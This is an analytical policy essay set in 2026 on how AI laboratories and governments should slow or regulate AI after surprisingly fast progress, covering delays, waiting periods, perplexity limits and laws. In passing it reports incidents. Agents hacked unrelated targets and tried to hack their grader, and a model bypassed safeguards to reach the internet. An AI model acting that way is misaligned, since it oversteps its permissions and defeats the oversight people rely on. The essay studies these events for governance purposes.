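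Institutions can also rewrite a threshold just as it starts to constrain them. In February 2026 Anthropic dropped its promise to stop training any model that reached a given threshold unless it could be certain the model would be safe. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* reports that one executive saw no sense in unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead". Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, objects that people had relied on the old promises when making important decisions. Anthropic then released four more versions of the policy by July.

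This is the most serious objection, because the company's reason was respectable. If a careful laboratory stops and less careful ones continue, the world may be no safer. An institution that knows a promise will look unwise when it falls due should instead promise something narrower, such as stopping if named competitors also stop. Many revisions are also harmless or useful, as the April clarification mostly was. An institution can keep those and discourage the others by making any weaker threshold wait to take effect for longer than the preparation it triggers, which for the testing office means more than eight months. A company can still abandon this delay rule unless a law or a contract with outsiders prevents it.

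The remaining objection is that the next surprise may be unrelated to any signpost. TEPCO could have watched the sea for years without learning anything about a reactor fault. No list of scenarios will be complete, but an institution can use surprise itself as a signpost. It might record 100 forecasts a year and hold a review within a month whenever a result carries at least 5 bits of surprise in the direction that worries it. If the forecasts are well calibrated, about three a year will reach that level by chance, which is a manageable number of reviews. A threshold of 7 bits would produce less than one false alarm a year. Nobody can plan the response without knowing what the review will be about, so the institution also needs some uncommitted money and staff with the authority to spend it.

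## When should an AI laboratory slow down after a surprise?

An AI laboratory should slow down after a surprise if its safety work has fallen behind its models and a delay would let that work catch up. OpenAI delayed training its most powerful models in September 2026, after one of them bypassed security safeguards and reached the internet without permission, as Lotz reports in *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* (2026). In November, Anthropic announced that it had put off training its next model by at least six weeks. Forecasters who modelled Anthropic's delay expect it to postpone dangerous capabilities by only two or three days.

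### What a delay can buy

Suppose a laboratory needs 12 months to finish the safeguards for a capability that it expects in 15 months. A surprise then shortens that forecast to nine months. Without a delay, the laboratory would spend three months with a dangerous model and unfinished safeguards, so a three-month delay would be very valuable. A fourth month would add much less. If the surprise had shortened the forecast only to 13 months, the laboratory would not need to slow down.

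Slowing down helps only if the laboratory spends the time on safeguards and the delay postpones the capability itself, not just one step towards it.

Rivals also limit what a delay can achieve. If a laboratory leads its nearest rival by *L* months and waits *d* months while rivals carry on, the wait postpones the capability's first arrival anywhere by the smaller of *d* and *L*. With a three-month lead, waiting two months postpones the first arrival by two months, but waiting five months postpones it by only three, because the rival gets there first.

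Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has given rough values for *L*. In a passage quoted in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026), he says the leading US companies are usually a few months or less apart, and usually lead Chinese models by no more than 6–12 months. So one American company acting alone can postpone the first arrival by at most a few months, and all of them together by at most 6–12 months. Amodei has also written that an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk. The American companies could delay by a year only if their lead were at the top of his range and they used all of it. They could not delay by two years unless China also slowed down or fell further behind.

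The formula assumes that rivals move at the same speed whatever the leader does. Rivals that learn by imitating the leader's models would slow down too, and the first arrival could then be delayed by more than *L*. Rivals that see a chance to overtake might instead raise more money and speed up.

It also matters who arrives first. One reader's comment on StanislavKrym's post imagines that things have an 80% chance of going well if the careful laboratory builds very powerful AI quickly, and a 60% chance if anyone else does. Suppose waiting would raise the careful laboratory's figure to 85%, but with some probability *q* would let a rival win. Waiting is better if

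85% × (1 − *q*) + 60% × *q* > 80%

which holds when *q* is below 20%. If the rival's chance of success were 75%, the laboratory could accept a *q* of up to 50%. The case against slowing down alone therefore depends heavily on how much safer the laboratory thinks it is than its rivals.

Every laboratory may think it is the careful one. If each accepts the 80% and 60% figures, each can have a good reason not to wait alone, even though all would prefer to wait together and get 85%. This is the main argument for agreed limits.

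### Why Amodei changed his mind

*We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, September 2026) calls for AI capabilities to improve more slowly. Amodei thought a pause made little sense when people proposed one in 2023, because nobody could say what to do with the extra time. The models of 2023 could not act coherently in the world or deceive people to any significant degree. Studying them to prevent such behaviour would have been like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Current models do show such behaviour, so researchers can learn from them how to train AI well and what goes wrong when they don't.

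On this argument, a laboratory whose lead lets it wait three months in total should use those months when safety research achieves the most per month. That is when models are capable enough to be worth studying but not yet too dangerous to study safely. Amodei thinks models are now at that stage.

Amodei said that AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer, mainly because AI was helping to build its successors, a process known as recursive self-improvement. He feared that this process could outrun people's ability to understand and control AI.

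The other reason was an incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. A large group of AI agents carried out cyberattacks on targets unrelated to their task and tried to hack the system grading them. Some agents sacrificed themselves for the group's success. Nobody was hurt and the economic damage was small, but Amodei feared that within 6–12 months a similar group might be able to take over much of the internet's infrastructure and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

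In the worked table's terms, the first reason raises the probability of fast progress and the second raises the loss if it happens. Either can justify a change of plan, but they need different evidence. The incident would still show that agents could behave badly together even if AI progress returned to its old rate, and rapid progress would be less alarming if researchers learned to prevent such behaviour.

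Amodei proposed a three-step plan. First, each leading company would give outside evaluators, such as METR, employee-like access to check whether it kept its promises. Anthropic committed to this step on its own, and banks already work with their regulators' supervisors in this way. Second, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and on limits to the pace of progress, with help from governments because some forms of coordination raise legal problems. Third, democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones. The steps need not happen in this order.

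The plan fits the calculations about leads fairly well. Evaluators make promises credible, a domestic agreement replaces a lead of a few months with one of 6–12 months, and only the international step could provide a year or two with any confidence. Amodei also wants the United States to keep its export controls, which could increase *L* by slowing China down.

According to Parekh (2026), in *‘All Together Now’ in AI*, the heads of OpenAI, xAI and Google DeepMind agreed publicly on the day the essay appeared. Agreeing required no sacrifice from them at that point, since the essay left open how much anyone would have to slow down.

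### What Anthropic did in November

Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, mostly proposed legislation but also announced measures Anthropic was taking on its own. The company had delayed pretraining, the first and usually largest stage of training, from November to January, mainly to improve the model's alignment and the security of its weights. Amodei stressed that Anthropic's delay, unlike OpenAI's, was not a response to an incident.

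The security work could help protect Anthropic's lead as well as the public. Anyone who stole the weights would almost catch up with Anthropic, so six weeks spent preventing theft might save more of the lead than it uses up.

*Anthropic Delays Its Next AI Model by Six Weeks* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Anthropic will extend the delay if it isn't satisfied with its progress by January. This is better than a fixed delay, because the time is useful only if the work gets done. But the company will be judging its own progress while losing more of its lead with each week it waits.

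Anthropic is also moving a significant number of researchers from capabilities to alignment and safety, according to the same comment on StanislavKrym's post that gave the 80% and 60% figures. The effect depends on how many people move and for how long. If the transfers slowed Anthropic's capabilities research by 5% for a year, it would lose about 18 days of progress. That could easily exceed the slowdown from delaying pretraining, and the transfers would directly strengthen the work that the delay is meant to help.

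Another reader asked whether the delay was real, since Anthropic might have just finished pretraining one set of models and planned to spend the next few weeks on later stages of training anyway. Someone replied that a fake delay would be an egregious breach of trust that some employee would probably expose. Evaluators inside the company could settle the question by comparing the old training schedule with the new one.

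The remaining measure is a 14-day waiting period. After training any model that advances the frontier, Anthropic will wait that long before using the model for research aimed at making later models more capable. Amodei calls this an experiment and suggests that the law should require 60 to 90 days. He calls the wait a "control rod" for the loop in which AI speeds up AI research, like the rods that slow the reaction in a nuclear reactor.

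### Why six weeks might gain only three days

Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, reports the AI Futures Project's estimate that the six-week delay to pretraining would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, because Anthropic's other research continues. When the training run starts in January, it can use everything the researchers have learned since November, so it should produce a better model than a November run would have.

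A rough calculation shows what the estimate implies. During the delay, researchers have to work with the current model instead of its successor. If the successor would make research *x* times faster, where 1 means no change, the time lost is

42 days × (1 − 1/*x*)

The loss is two to three days if the successor speeds up research by 5–8%, about eight days if it speeds up research by 25%, and 21 days if it doubles the speed. The AI Futures Project's model is more complicated than this calculation, but the low estimate makes sense if each new model is only slightly better at research than the last.

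That assumption could be wrong. Anthropic's models were improving unusually fast in late 2026, and the project's previous forecasts had badly underestimated how much AI was speeding up research. Lifland and colleagues themselves think the model slightly underestimates the effect of the delay. If a dangerous capability could come only from a larger pretraining run, and other research did nothing to improve that run, the delay would postpone the capability by the full six weeks.

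The actual delay could also be shorter than the estimate, because Anthropic could spend the six weeks using its idle pretraining chips for experiments that speed up later progress. Using them for safety research instead would avoid shortening the delay and would advance the safety work.

Even if the estimate is right, the delay may be worth more than three extra days. It gives the security staff six more weeks before training begins on one particular model, which needs protection even if it isn't catastrophically dangerous. But it adds only a few days to the time available to solve alignment before much more powerful AI arrives.

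The waiting period does better because Anthropic would apply it to each new model. *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) uses the AI Futures Project's model to study how the waiting period would affect the arrival of superintelligence (AI far more capable than people).

| Measure | Milestone | Estimated delay | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six-week delay to one pretraining run | Dangerous capabilities | 2–3 days | Lifland |
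| 14-day wait for each new model | Full automation of AI research | About 2 weeks | Lifland |
| 14-day wait for each new model | Automation of nearly all white-collar work | About 4 weeks | Lifland |
| 14-day wait for each new model | Superintelligence | 37 days | Gould and Bostock |
| 60–90-day wait for each new model | Full automation of AI research | About 2 months | Lifland |
| 60–90-day wait for each new model | Automation of nearly all white-collar work | 3.5–5 months | Lifland |
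| 60-day wait for each new model | Superintelligence | 126 days | Gould and Bostock |

The two sets of estimates agree fairly well, but this is weak support because both come from the same family of models. Gould and Bostock explain that the delays are short because research continues with the best model already in use, which is only slightly behind the newest. With six more generations of models, if all research stopped during each 14-day wait, the total delay would be 84 days, more than twice their estimate.

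Gould and Bostock point out that none of this would provide the year or two that Amodei wants. A 60-day wait gains 2.1 days for each day of waiting, so at that rate, gaining a year would require waiting almost six months per model. The wait would probably need to be even longer, because a 14-day wait gains more per day than a 60-day wait, which suggests diminishing returns.

The estimates also assume that the wait applies throughout the period of rapid acceleration. For the longer wait, Lifland assumes that every small improvement is covered. A company could weaken the rule by improving its models in steps too small to count as advancing the frontier. If only Anthropic waits, the formula for leads still applies. A 37-day delay is probably within its lead, but a four-month delay might not be.

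### OpenAI's proposal to limit perplexity

OpenAI wants laboratories to agree on limits instead. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed on 22 November in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026) that laboratories promise not to pass certain levels of perplexity and other measures until they reach a concrete milestone in understanding and monitoring AI behaviour.

Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text. During pretraining, a model learns to give a probability to each possible next piece of text. If it gives probability *p* to the piece that comes next, the surprise is log2(1/*p*) bits, as it is for a forecaster. The model's pretraining loss is the average surprise over a large amount of text it hasn't seen. A loss of *H* bits corresponds to a perplexity of 2^*H*, and lower values of both mean better predictions. For example, a loss of 3 bits means a perplexity of 8, as if the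 model were choosing between eight equally likely pieces.

Pachocki also published OpenAI's own figures, which fell from about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 to under 0.8 for the newest models (Stanciuc, 2026, *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models*). Perplexity cannot be lower than 1, so these must be losses. Publishing them revealed to competitors how far OpenAI had got, but Pachocki thought that was worth it to help establish shared safety measures.

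A week later Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's chief executive and president, took up the idea in *People must remain in control of the future*. They want limits on how far AI may exceed people's abilities. The limits could loosen as safety methods improve and people become more capable, but a laboratory would have to show adequate safeguards before it passed each one. Constantin (2026) notes in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that they did not say where the first limit should be, who would check that laboratories stayed within it, or what would happen to a laboratory that exceeded it.

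Pachocki's measure is a number, so it leaves less room for argument than a judgement that a model is safe. It has also kept falling as models improved, while many benchmarks have saturated. In Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026), Cotra calls it a natural measure for setting limits.

On 4 December, Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, published the company's figures in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) and offered to work on shared measures. But he also set out three drawbacks of limiting pretraining loss.

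The measure misses everything that models learn after pretraining. In the next stage, reinforcement learning, a model practises tasks such as writing code and receives rewards for good results. 凤凰网's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026), a Chinese news report, reports Kaplan's comparison of four OpenAI models on Anthropic's index of capabilities.

| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
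| GPT-4o | Almost the same as o1 | 127 |
| o1 | Almost the same as GPT-4o | 142.5 |
| GPT-4.5 | Lower than o3 | 137 |
| o3 | Higher than GPT-4.5 | 149 |

A loss limit set between GPT-4.5's loss and o3's would have stopped GPT-4.5 and allowed o3, even though o3 was more capable. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, adds that GPT-4o and o3 had roughly the same loss, although their scores were 22 points apart.

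Don't Worry About the Vase observes that the loss of OpenAI's models hardly changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years later. A limit just below GPT-4's loss would therefore have allowed nearly all of OpenAI's progress in that time, including most of the advances in coding and mathematics that surprised forecasters. But the loss has been falling quickly again since GPT-5.3, so a limit set now would constrain OpenAI much more, at least until it found another way to improve its models. The philosopher Toby Ord suspects that the shape of the loss curve comes partly from how OpenAI measured it, and the company admits that it used only a small amount of text.

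Kaplan's next objection is that a laboratory could cheat by changing how it trains a model so that the loss looks worse but the model is no less capable. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026) give an extreme example in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*. A model that never produces the letter Z gives zero probability to any text containing one, so its perplexity is infinite, but it could still be extremely capable. Auditors would notice that trick, but they might struggle to tell whether a subtler change was cheating or ordinary research. Laboratories also divide text into pieces in different ways, which makes their scores hard to compare even if nobody cheats.

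Finally, Kaplan fears that the limit on pretraining would push laboratories towards reinforcement learning, which may be more likely to produce models with unintended aims. Anthropic has thousands of reinforcement learning environments, and flaws in some of them helped cause recent incidents. If Kaplan is right about this, the limit could make models more dangerous at a given level of capability.

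Larsen and colleagues accept many of these problems and still support the proposal. They think further training may already be enough to turn existing pretrained models into an AI that can take over AI research. They worry more about overhang, meaning progress that a laboratory has made but isn't using. Researchers would keep finding better training methods while the limit was in force. If the laboratory then broke or left the agreement, or someone stole the methods, capabilities could jump almost to the level they would have reached without the limit.

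Most ways of slowing down leave an overhang, which lets progress jump when the slowdown ends. A laboratory that moves chips from capabilities to safety can move them back, and one that holds back a finished model can start using it at any time. Larsen and colleagues reply that the benefit of the time gained before the jump may still outweigh the harm of faster progress afterwards. Laboratories could also loosen the limits gradually. Larsen and colleagues would prefer to add a limit on research into better training methods, which would reduce the overhang directly but be harder to check than a score.

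Kaplan would keep tracking pretraining loss but add measures of the finished model's capabilities, its ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI is speeding up AI research. 凤凰网 reports that Kaplan also sees these measures as a complement to the waiting period. Combining them handles the o3 case, but laboratories would have to agree beforehand on what to do when the measures give conflicting results.

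Limits on computing power alone would have similar gaps. Most of the Claude models that Anthropic released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, used fewer than 10^26 operations in training, so a limit at that level would not have stopped them. Kaplan still thinks computing power may be the most important resource for AI research, so limiting the total computing power a laboratory uses for research, as Lifland favours, could work better than limiting individual models.

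### Pause, pace or carry on

Lifland and the rest of the AI Futures Project want to go much further than Amodei. They would pause AI research and development as soon as possible, to gain time and to show China that the United States is serious. They would then try very hard to negotiate an international slowdown. If China seemed determined to race regardless, American companies would resume, as slowly as they could without losing to China.

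This plan is attractive because it might provide many years, which no American slowdown can do alone. Its main drawback is that it uses up the American lead. If negotiations took six months and failed, a lead of 6–12 months would have shrunk to between zero and six months. The plan would be safer with a deadline, or if the pause began only once talks were under way. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* suggests that it may be good to begin with domestic regulation, which could also make an American offer more credible.

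In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, the mathematician Olle Häggström (2026) compares AI development to driving at 90 km/h in thick fog, somewhere near the edge of the Grand Canyon. He thinks the driver should stop, and that Amodei is offering to slow to 85. If superintelligence were two years away, slowing from 90 to 85 would delay it by about 43 days, which is close to Gould and Bostock's modelled estimate of 37 days for the 14-day wait. But the analogy leaves out other laboratories. If the danger comes from whichever laboratory reaches the edge first, stopping only one of them protects nobody.

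Amodei rejects a halt as "both infeasible and undesirable". He does not want authoritarian states to build powerful AI first, he expects great benefits from it, and he believes that companies can build it safely. He also thinks Anthropic should stay near the front, because a leading company has more influence over how others behave. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, objects that leading also encourages others to speed up. Amodei concedes that a company can set an example from second place, though less powerfully. This concession weakens the argument for staying ahead, but a laboratory that fell far behind would have less to bargain with in any agreement.

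Others oppose slowing down at all, including Jensen Huang, the head of the chip maker Nvidia, who dissented two days before Amodei published the September essay. Nvidia profits from rapid AI development, but this doesn't make the arguments on that side wrong. In July, more than 1,100 employees of leading laboratories had asked the US government to support an international effort to pace AI. The AI Daily Brief's *The AI Industry Asks Government to Slow It Down* (2026) lists the main criticisms of this request, including that the signatories were naive about China, that established companies could use the rules to keep out competitors, and that the laboratories could stop by themselves. The formula for leads partly answers the last criticism, because a laboratory that stops by itself can delay the capability by no more than its lead.

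The most serious argument for carrying on is that a year's delay would also harm people, by postponing AI's benefits. Amodei thinks AI could cure most major diseases within 5–10 years, and his father died of a disease that doctors learned to cure a few years later.

A person with 40 years to live might think advanced AI would make each year twice as good. They would lose the equivalent of one ordinary year of life from a year's delay, and 80 from a fatal catastrophe. For them, the delay is worthwhile if it lowers the chance of catastrophe by more than 1.25 percentage points. Someone dying of a disease that AI might soon cure could reasonably demand a much larger reduction, and someone who also cares about future generations would accept a much smaller one. For the first person, a three-day delay needs to lower the risk by only about 0.01 percentage points. Lost benefits are therefore a weak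 objection to very short delays, though such delays also do little good.

That part of the dispute is about values, and better forecasts of AI progress would not resolve it. How much a slowdown would help China depends on how far behind Chinese laboratories are, how much they learn from American models, and whether their government would accept and keep an agreement. People who agree on how fast AI is improving can still disagree on all of these.

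People who want to slow down and people who see no urgency disagree about how soon AI will reach particular capabilities. If AI that can automate AI research is 15 years away, a laboratory gains little by slowing down and using up its lead now. Each time progress is surprisingly fast, people who see no urgency should become more willing to slow down, by an amount that depends on what they had expected.

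Amodei and Lifland, however, both expect very rapid progress but disagree about how long it will take to make superintelligence safe. Amodei thinks a year or two of extra work would greatly reduce the risk, while Lifland thinks making the risk very small will take many years. These are also forecasts, but they concern safety research, which has far fewer recorded predictions to learn from. Another surprisingly capable model would do little to settle the disagreement. Evidence that researchers could reliably predict and correct a new model's behaviour would support Amodei's view, and repeated failures on models they had months to study would support Lifland's. Amodei says Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely. To make that condition usable, the company would have to name in advance the results that would convince it.

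## How should regulators respond to faster progress than they planned for?

A regulator surprised by fast AI progress should begin with measures that help however fast AI advances, such as incident reporting, outside testing and stronger cyber defences. It should put an expiry date on anything more restrictive. Governments have only partly done this. In 2026 the US government relied mainly on voluntary agreements, plus one unpublished order that led Anthropic to withdraw two models for 19 days. The European Union moved to postpone part of its AI law.

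### Too early or too late

In *The Social Control of Technology* (1980), the British technology policy scholar David Collingridge described what is now called the Collingridge dilemma. While a technology is new, a government could easily redirect it but doesn't know what harm it will do. By the time the harm is clear, people and businesses depend on the technology, and changing it is slow and expensive. One of his examples was a British royal commission on the motor car in the 1900s, which thought the most serious problem was dust from untarred roads.

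The International AI Safety Report describes an "evidence dilemma", which Xavier (2026) applies to government in *Governing frontier general-purpose AI in the public sector*. Acting early may lock in weak or badly aimed rules, while waiting for better evidence may leave people exposed to serious harm.

Fast progress makes both sides of the dilemma worse, because businesses come to depend on AI sooner and officials get no extra time to learn what it does.

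Collingridge favored decisions whose mistakes people can discover quickly and correct easily. This works well for choosing between rules, but some of the mistakes that regulators fear, such as letting a company publish the weights of a dangerous model, can't be corrected.

### How delay magnifies an error about speed

The European Commission proposed the EU's AI Act in April 2021, before ChatGPT existed. The draft sorted AI systems into risk tiers by use. Reuel and Undheim (2024) recount in *Generative AI Needs Adaptive Governance* that foundation models, the general-purpose models behind chatbots, did not fit any tier because they had no single use. Legislators had to add rules for them midway through the negotiations. Reuel and Undheim think the Act might have been largely ineffective for these models if they had become popular after it passed. The added rules took effect in August 2025,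 more than four years after the proposal, and the Commission could not fine companies for breaking them until August 2026.

A long delay before a rule takes effect turns a modest error about the speed of AI progress into a large error about what models can do by then. Suppose officials write a rule for the models they expect when it takes effect, assuming that time horizons double every seven months, when they actually double every 3.6 months.

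| Time to make or change the rule | Growth they expect | Actual growth | Size of the error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 1.8-fold | 3.2-fold | 1.75-fold |
| 18 months | 5.9-fold | 32-fold | 5.4-fold |
| 36 months | 35-fold | 1,024-fold | 29-fold |

The officials make the same mistake about the pace in every row. An agency that can change a rule in six months can tolerate a bad forecast, while a legislature that needs three years must forecast very well or write rules that don't depend on the forecast. A time horizon 29 times as long doesn't mean 29 times as much danger. Slow rulemaking is also less of a problem when the effects being regulated spread slowly, such as those of using AI in hiring.

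In his 2025 essay *Powerless Predictions*, Leicht points out that a proposal can become obsolete while it is being developed. He also thinks AI laws mostly pass during short windows, for example after the first major misuse, so people need to have proposals ready. He advises policy organisations to bet on one specific prediction and prepare for it thoroughly. If they make different bets, at least one should be ready whatever happens. This is sensible for a campaign group, which can fail without much harm to anyone else, but it would be bad advice for a regulator, since a country usually has only one.

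### Reporting and access

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, covers developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations. They must report critical safety incidents to the state's emergency services office within 15 days, or alert the authorities within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. Developers with revenue above $500 million a year must also publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks and, every three months, send the state a summary of their assessments of the risks from using their models internally.

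SB 53's duty to report on internal use matters most after a surprise about AI R&D acceleration, because that acceleration happens inside the company before any product appears. But the reports are summaries written by the company, which are weak evidence, and the law gives the state no power to test the models itself.

The EU's AI Act requires companies to evaluate models that it treats as posing "systemic risk", reduce the risks they find, and report serious incidents without undue delay. The Act's voluntary code gives companies five days to report a serious security breach, such as the theft of a model's weights. The European Commission can also demand access to a model and appoint independent experts to evaluate it.

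Penalties also differ greatly. A violation of SB 53 costs at most $1 million, about what Anthropic earned every eight minutes in September 2026. The EU can fine providers of general-purpose models up to 3% of their worldwide annual turnover, or roughly $2 billion for a company of Anthropic's size.

### Thresholds that officials can change

Both laws use training computation to decide which models to cover. The EU presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 operations. Article 51(3) of the Act's final text lets the Commission change this threshold or add other indicators, although Reuel and Undheim criticise the Act for having no provision to update the figure. The Commission makes these changes through a delegated act, a type of rule that takes effect unless the European Parliament or the member states object within three months, or six if they ask for more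 time. The Commission can also designate an individual model that falls below the threshold.

California's SB 53 does not cover models trained with fewer than 10^26 operations, however capable they are, and only a new law can change that threshold. From 2027, the state's technology department must recommend updates every year, which is useful, but they take effect only if the legislature passes them.

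A fixed threshold in a law also gives companies a reason to stay just below it. Reuel and Undheim expect some companies to split a model into several products, each trained with slightly less computation than the threshold. Leicht writes that the growing imprecision of such thresholds contributed to the veto of SB 1047, the stricter Californian bill that came before SB 53.

Xavier would go further than adjustable numbers by having some controls take effect automatically when particular capabilities or types of incident appear. Public bodies would review the framework every three or six months to check that it remains usable whether AI progress slows, continues or accelerates. The framework is untested, and a government that adopted it would still face the usual problems of choosing triggers and deciding who judges whether they have been met.

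Reuel and Undheim accept that adaptive regulation, which lets officials change rules easily, can leave companies unsure what the law will require and give industry more chances to influence it. For example, a company that loses an argument about a threshold can try again at the next review.

### Rules with an expiry date

A temporary rule lets a government act on a surprise that it doesn't yet understand. Suppose a restriction does 10 units of net good a month if fast progress continues, and 2 units of net harm a month if it doesn't. If the legislature has a 20% chance each year of repealing an unneeded rule, one with no expiry date would last five years on average and do 120 units of harm, compared with 36 for a rule that expires after 18 months.

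An expiry date risks letting the rule lapse while people still need it. If the legislature failed to renew it and took a year to pass another, the loss would be 120 units. If the surprise is equally likely to last or fade, the expiry date is worth having as long as the chance of a failed renewal is below 70%. That threshold drops to 17.5% if the surprise has an 80% chance of lasting. An expiry date therefore makes most sense when officials are very unsure whether a surprise will last.

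Giving rules an expiry date assumes that legislators will let unneeded ones lapse, and often they don't. The USA PATRIOT Act, which became law within seven weeks of the terrorist attacks of September 2001, set 16 surveillance provisions to expire at the end of 2005. In 2006 Congress made 14 of them permanent. Some may have deserved it, but by then agencies had built their work around the new powers. Rules can therefore become entrenched in the same way as technologies in Collingridge's dilemma, which are hard to change once people depend on them.

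A stronger expiry clause would require that, before any renewal, independent reviewers publish their answer to a specific question, such as whether the capability that prompted the rule has appeared. Otherwise, people will vote on renewal mostly according to whether they are willing to risk blame for the next incident.

### Emergency powers

Some surprises require an immediate response. The European Commission can require a company to restrict, withdraw or recall a general-purpose AI model. The US government has improvised with powers written for other purposes.

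Regulators need reliable information to use emergency powers well. Rich Girven of RAND describes 52 crisis exercises with policymakers, researchers and people from industry. In one scenario, which groups played six times, China announces a $200 billion programme to build AGI within a year. An American company then claims to have built AGI already and asks Washington for immediate support. The exercises repeatedly showed that the government needed a credible way to check technical claims and the ability to act much faster than usual. Players in a two-hour game may behave differently from officials in a real crisis, but an agency without people to test such claims won't be able to recruit them once an emergency has begun.

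### What the United States did

On 2 June 2026 President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*. It set up a voluntary framework that gives the government up to a month before release to examine the most advanced models for national security risks. An unsigned draft had allowed 90 days. The Treasury, the Defense Department, the National Security Agency and others were to develop classified tests of models' cyber abilities and decide which models the framework would cover, according to IAPP's *Unpacking the White House executive order on frontier AI cybersecurity*.

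Officials can change this threshold without a new law, and companies will find it hard to train models to pass tests they can't see. But the public can't tell whether the threshold is sensible. Olaizola Rosenblat (2026), in *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight*, sees the order as a useful framework that should have been mandatory. Heath (2026), in *AI ‘Regulation’ in the Chokepoint State*, is more worried that it relies on broad executive discretion, which bypasses ordinary rulemaking and accountability.

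Ten days later the government intervened much more forcefully. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) describes a letter ordering Anthropic to obtain a licence before exporting or transferring its Mythos and Fable models. The requirement covered access by any foreign person anywhere, including Anthropic's foreign employees. Anthropic disabled Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for everyone. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* reports that the government did not publish the letter, which cited "national security authorities".

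The controls ended on 30 June, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Commerce Department terminated export controls*, and access returned the next day. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick cited a new evaluation of "diversion risks", meaning the risk that the models would reach people who should not have them (Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*). By then, Anthropic had added more safeguards (Washington Examiner's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s advanced Mythos and Fable models*).

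The action did fairly well by Collingridge's standard, since the government reversed it within three weeks. But nobody outside could tell whether it was justified, whether the new safeguards fixed the problem, or what another company should do to avoid the same treatment. The action also makes the voluntary framework look less voluntary, because a company that declines a review now knows what the government can do. *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) calls the arrangement a de facto licensing system. As of mid-October, the administration had not published the framework, so it was unclear which models it covered or whether participating companies could also share models with other governments.

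On 29 September Trump and the leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, sets out its four layers of control:

- controls on a model's capabilities and alignment during training and use, including measures to stop it hacking other systems
- an internal team that checks whether those controls work
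- an independent outside auditor or evaluator
- an independent committee of the board, which receives the reports and makes sure that the company fixes the problems

The accord creates no legal requirements, though Trump called it "morally binding". His adviser David Sacks treated the work as finished, while Amodei called it only "a start", according to Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*. Its layers resemble how banks manage risk, but a supervisor would step in if a bank ignored them, whereas an AI company that ignores the accord might face only criticism in the press.

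### What the European Union did

In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing the AI Act's rules for high-risk uses, such as hiring and credit scoring, which were due to apply in August 2026. The Commission argued that the technical standards companies needed in order to comply were late, and it wanted to reduce the burden on business. The rules for general-purpose models stayed on schedule. In spring 2026 the European Parliament and the member states backed new dates for the high-risk rules: December 2027 for most uses and August 2028 for AI built into products such as medical devices.

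The EU delayed some of its rules while AI was progressing faster than forecasters expected. This may be more reasonable than it sounds, because employers and hospitals adopt AI much more slowly than laboratories improve it. A 16-month delay to rules on their use of AI does less harm than the same delay to rules about the most capable models, for which it would be a bad precedent.

### Which of these were responses to a surprise?

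Governments rarely record what they expected AI to do, so it is hard to prove that any of them was surprised. The reasons they give for changing their plans are some indication.

| Action | Binding? | Main stated reason | Response to a surprise? |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53, signed September 2025 | Yes | Transparency about catastrophic risk | Mostly not; it followed an earlier bill that the governor vetoed |
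| EU delay, proposed November 2025 | Yes, once adopted | Late standards and the burden on business | No |
| US executive order, June 2026 | No | Cybersecurity and American leadership | Probably in part |
| Export controls on Anthropic, June 2026 | Yes | National security | Unclear, because the letter is secret |
| White House accord, September 2026 | No | Safety controls for frontier models | Yes, but to incidents more than speed |

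The accord followed a series of incidents at Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta in which models reached outside systems during testing. Those incidents concern how models behave, and better controls would be needed even if progress had been slow. None of the five actions clearly began with officials discovering that their forecast of AI progress was wrong and asking which plans depended on it.

### Amodei's five principles for Congress

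In his November essay, Amodei proposes a law that would respond directly to the pace of progress. Stanton (2026) summarises the five principles in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*.

1. Companies would assess the risks whenever they begin training a new frontier model or start using one internally, and would disclose serious incidents.
2. Government agencies, or outside organisations they license, would test every frontier model. The government could block a release, a training run or internal use if the risk to the public was unacceptable.
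3. Every frontier company would give embedded evaluators roughly the same access as employees.
4. A "speed limit" would prevent full recursive self-improvement, perhaps through a waiting period before a company uses a new model to improve later ones.
5. The law would moderate how fast AI capabilities advance across the industry.

The testing principle would make the June framework mandatory and extend it to models that a company never sells. Amodei wants any decision to block a model to follow a defined administrative process, to avoid "arbitrary, secretive judgement calls". Such a process would have considerably changed the June action against his company.

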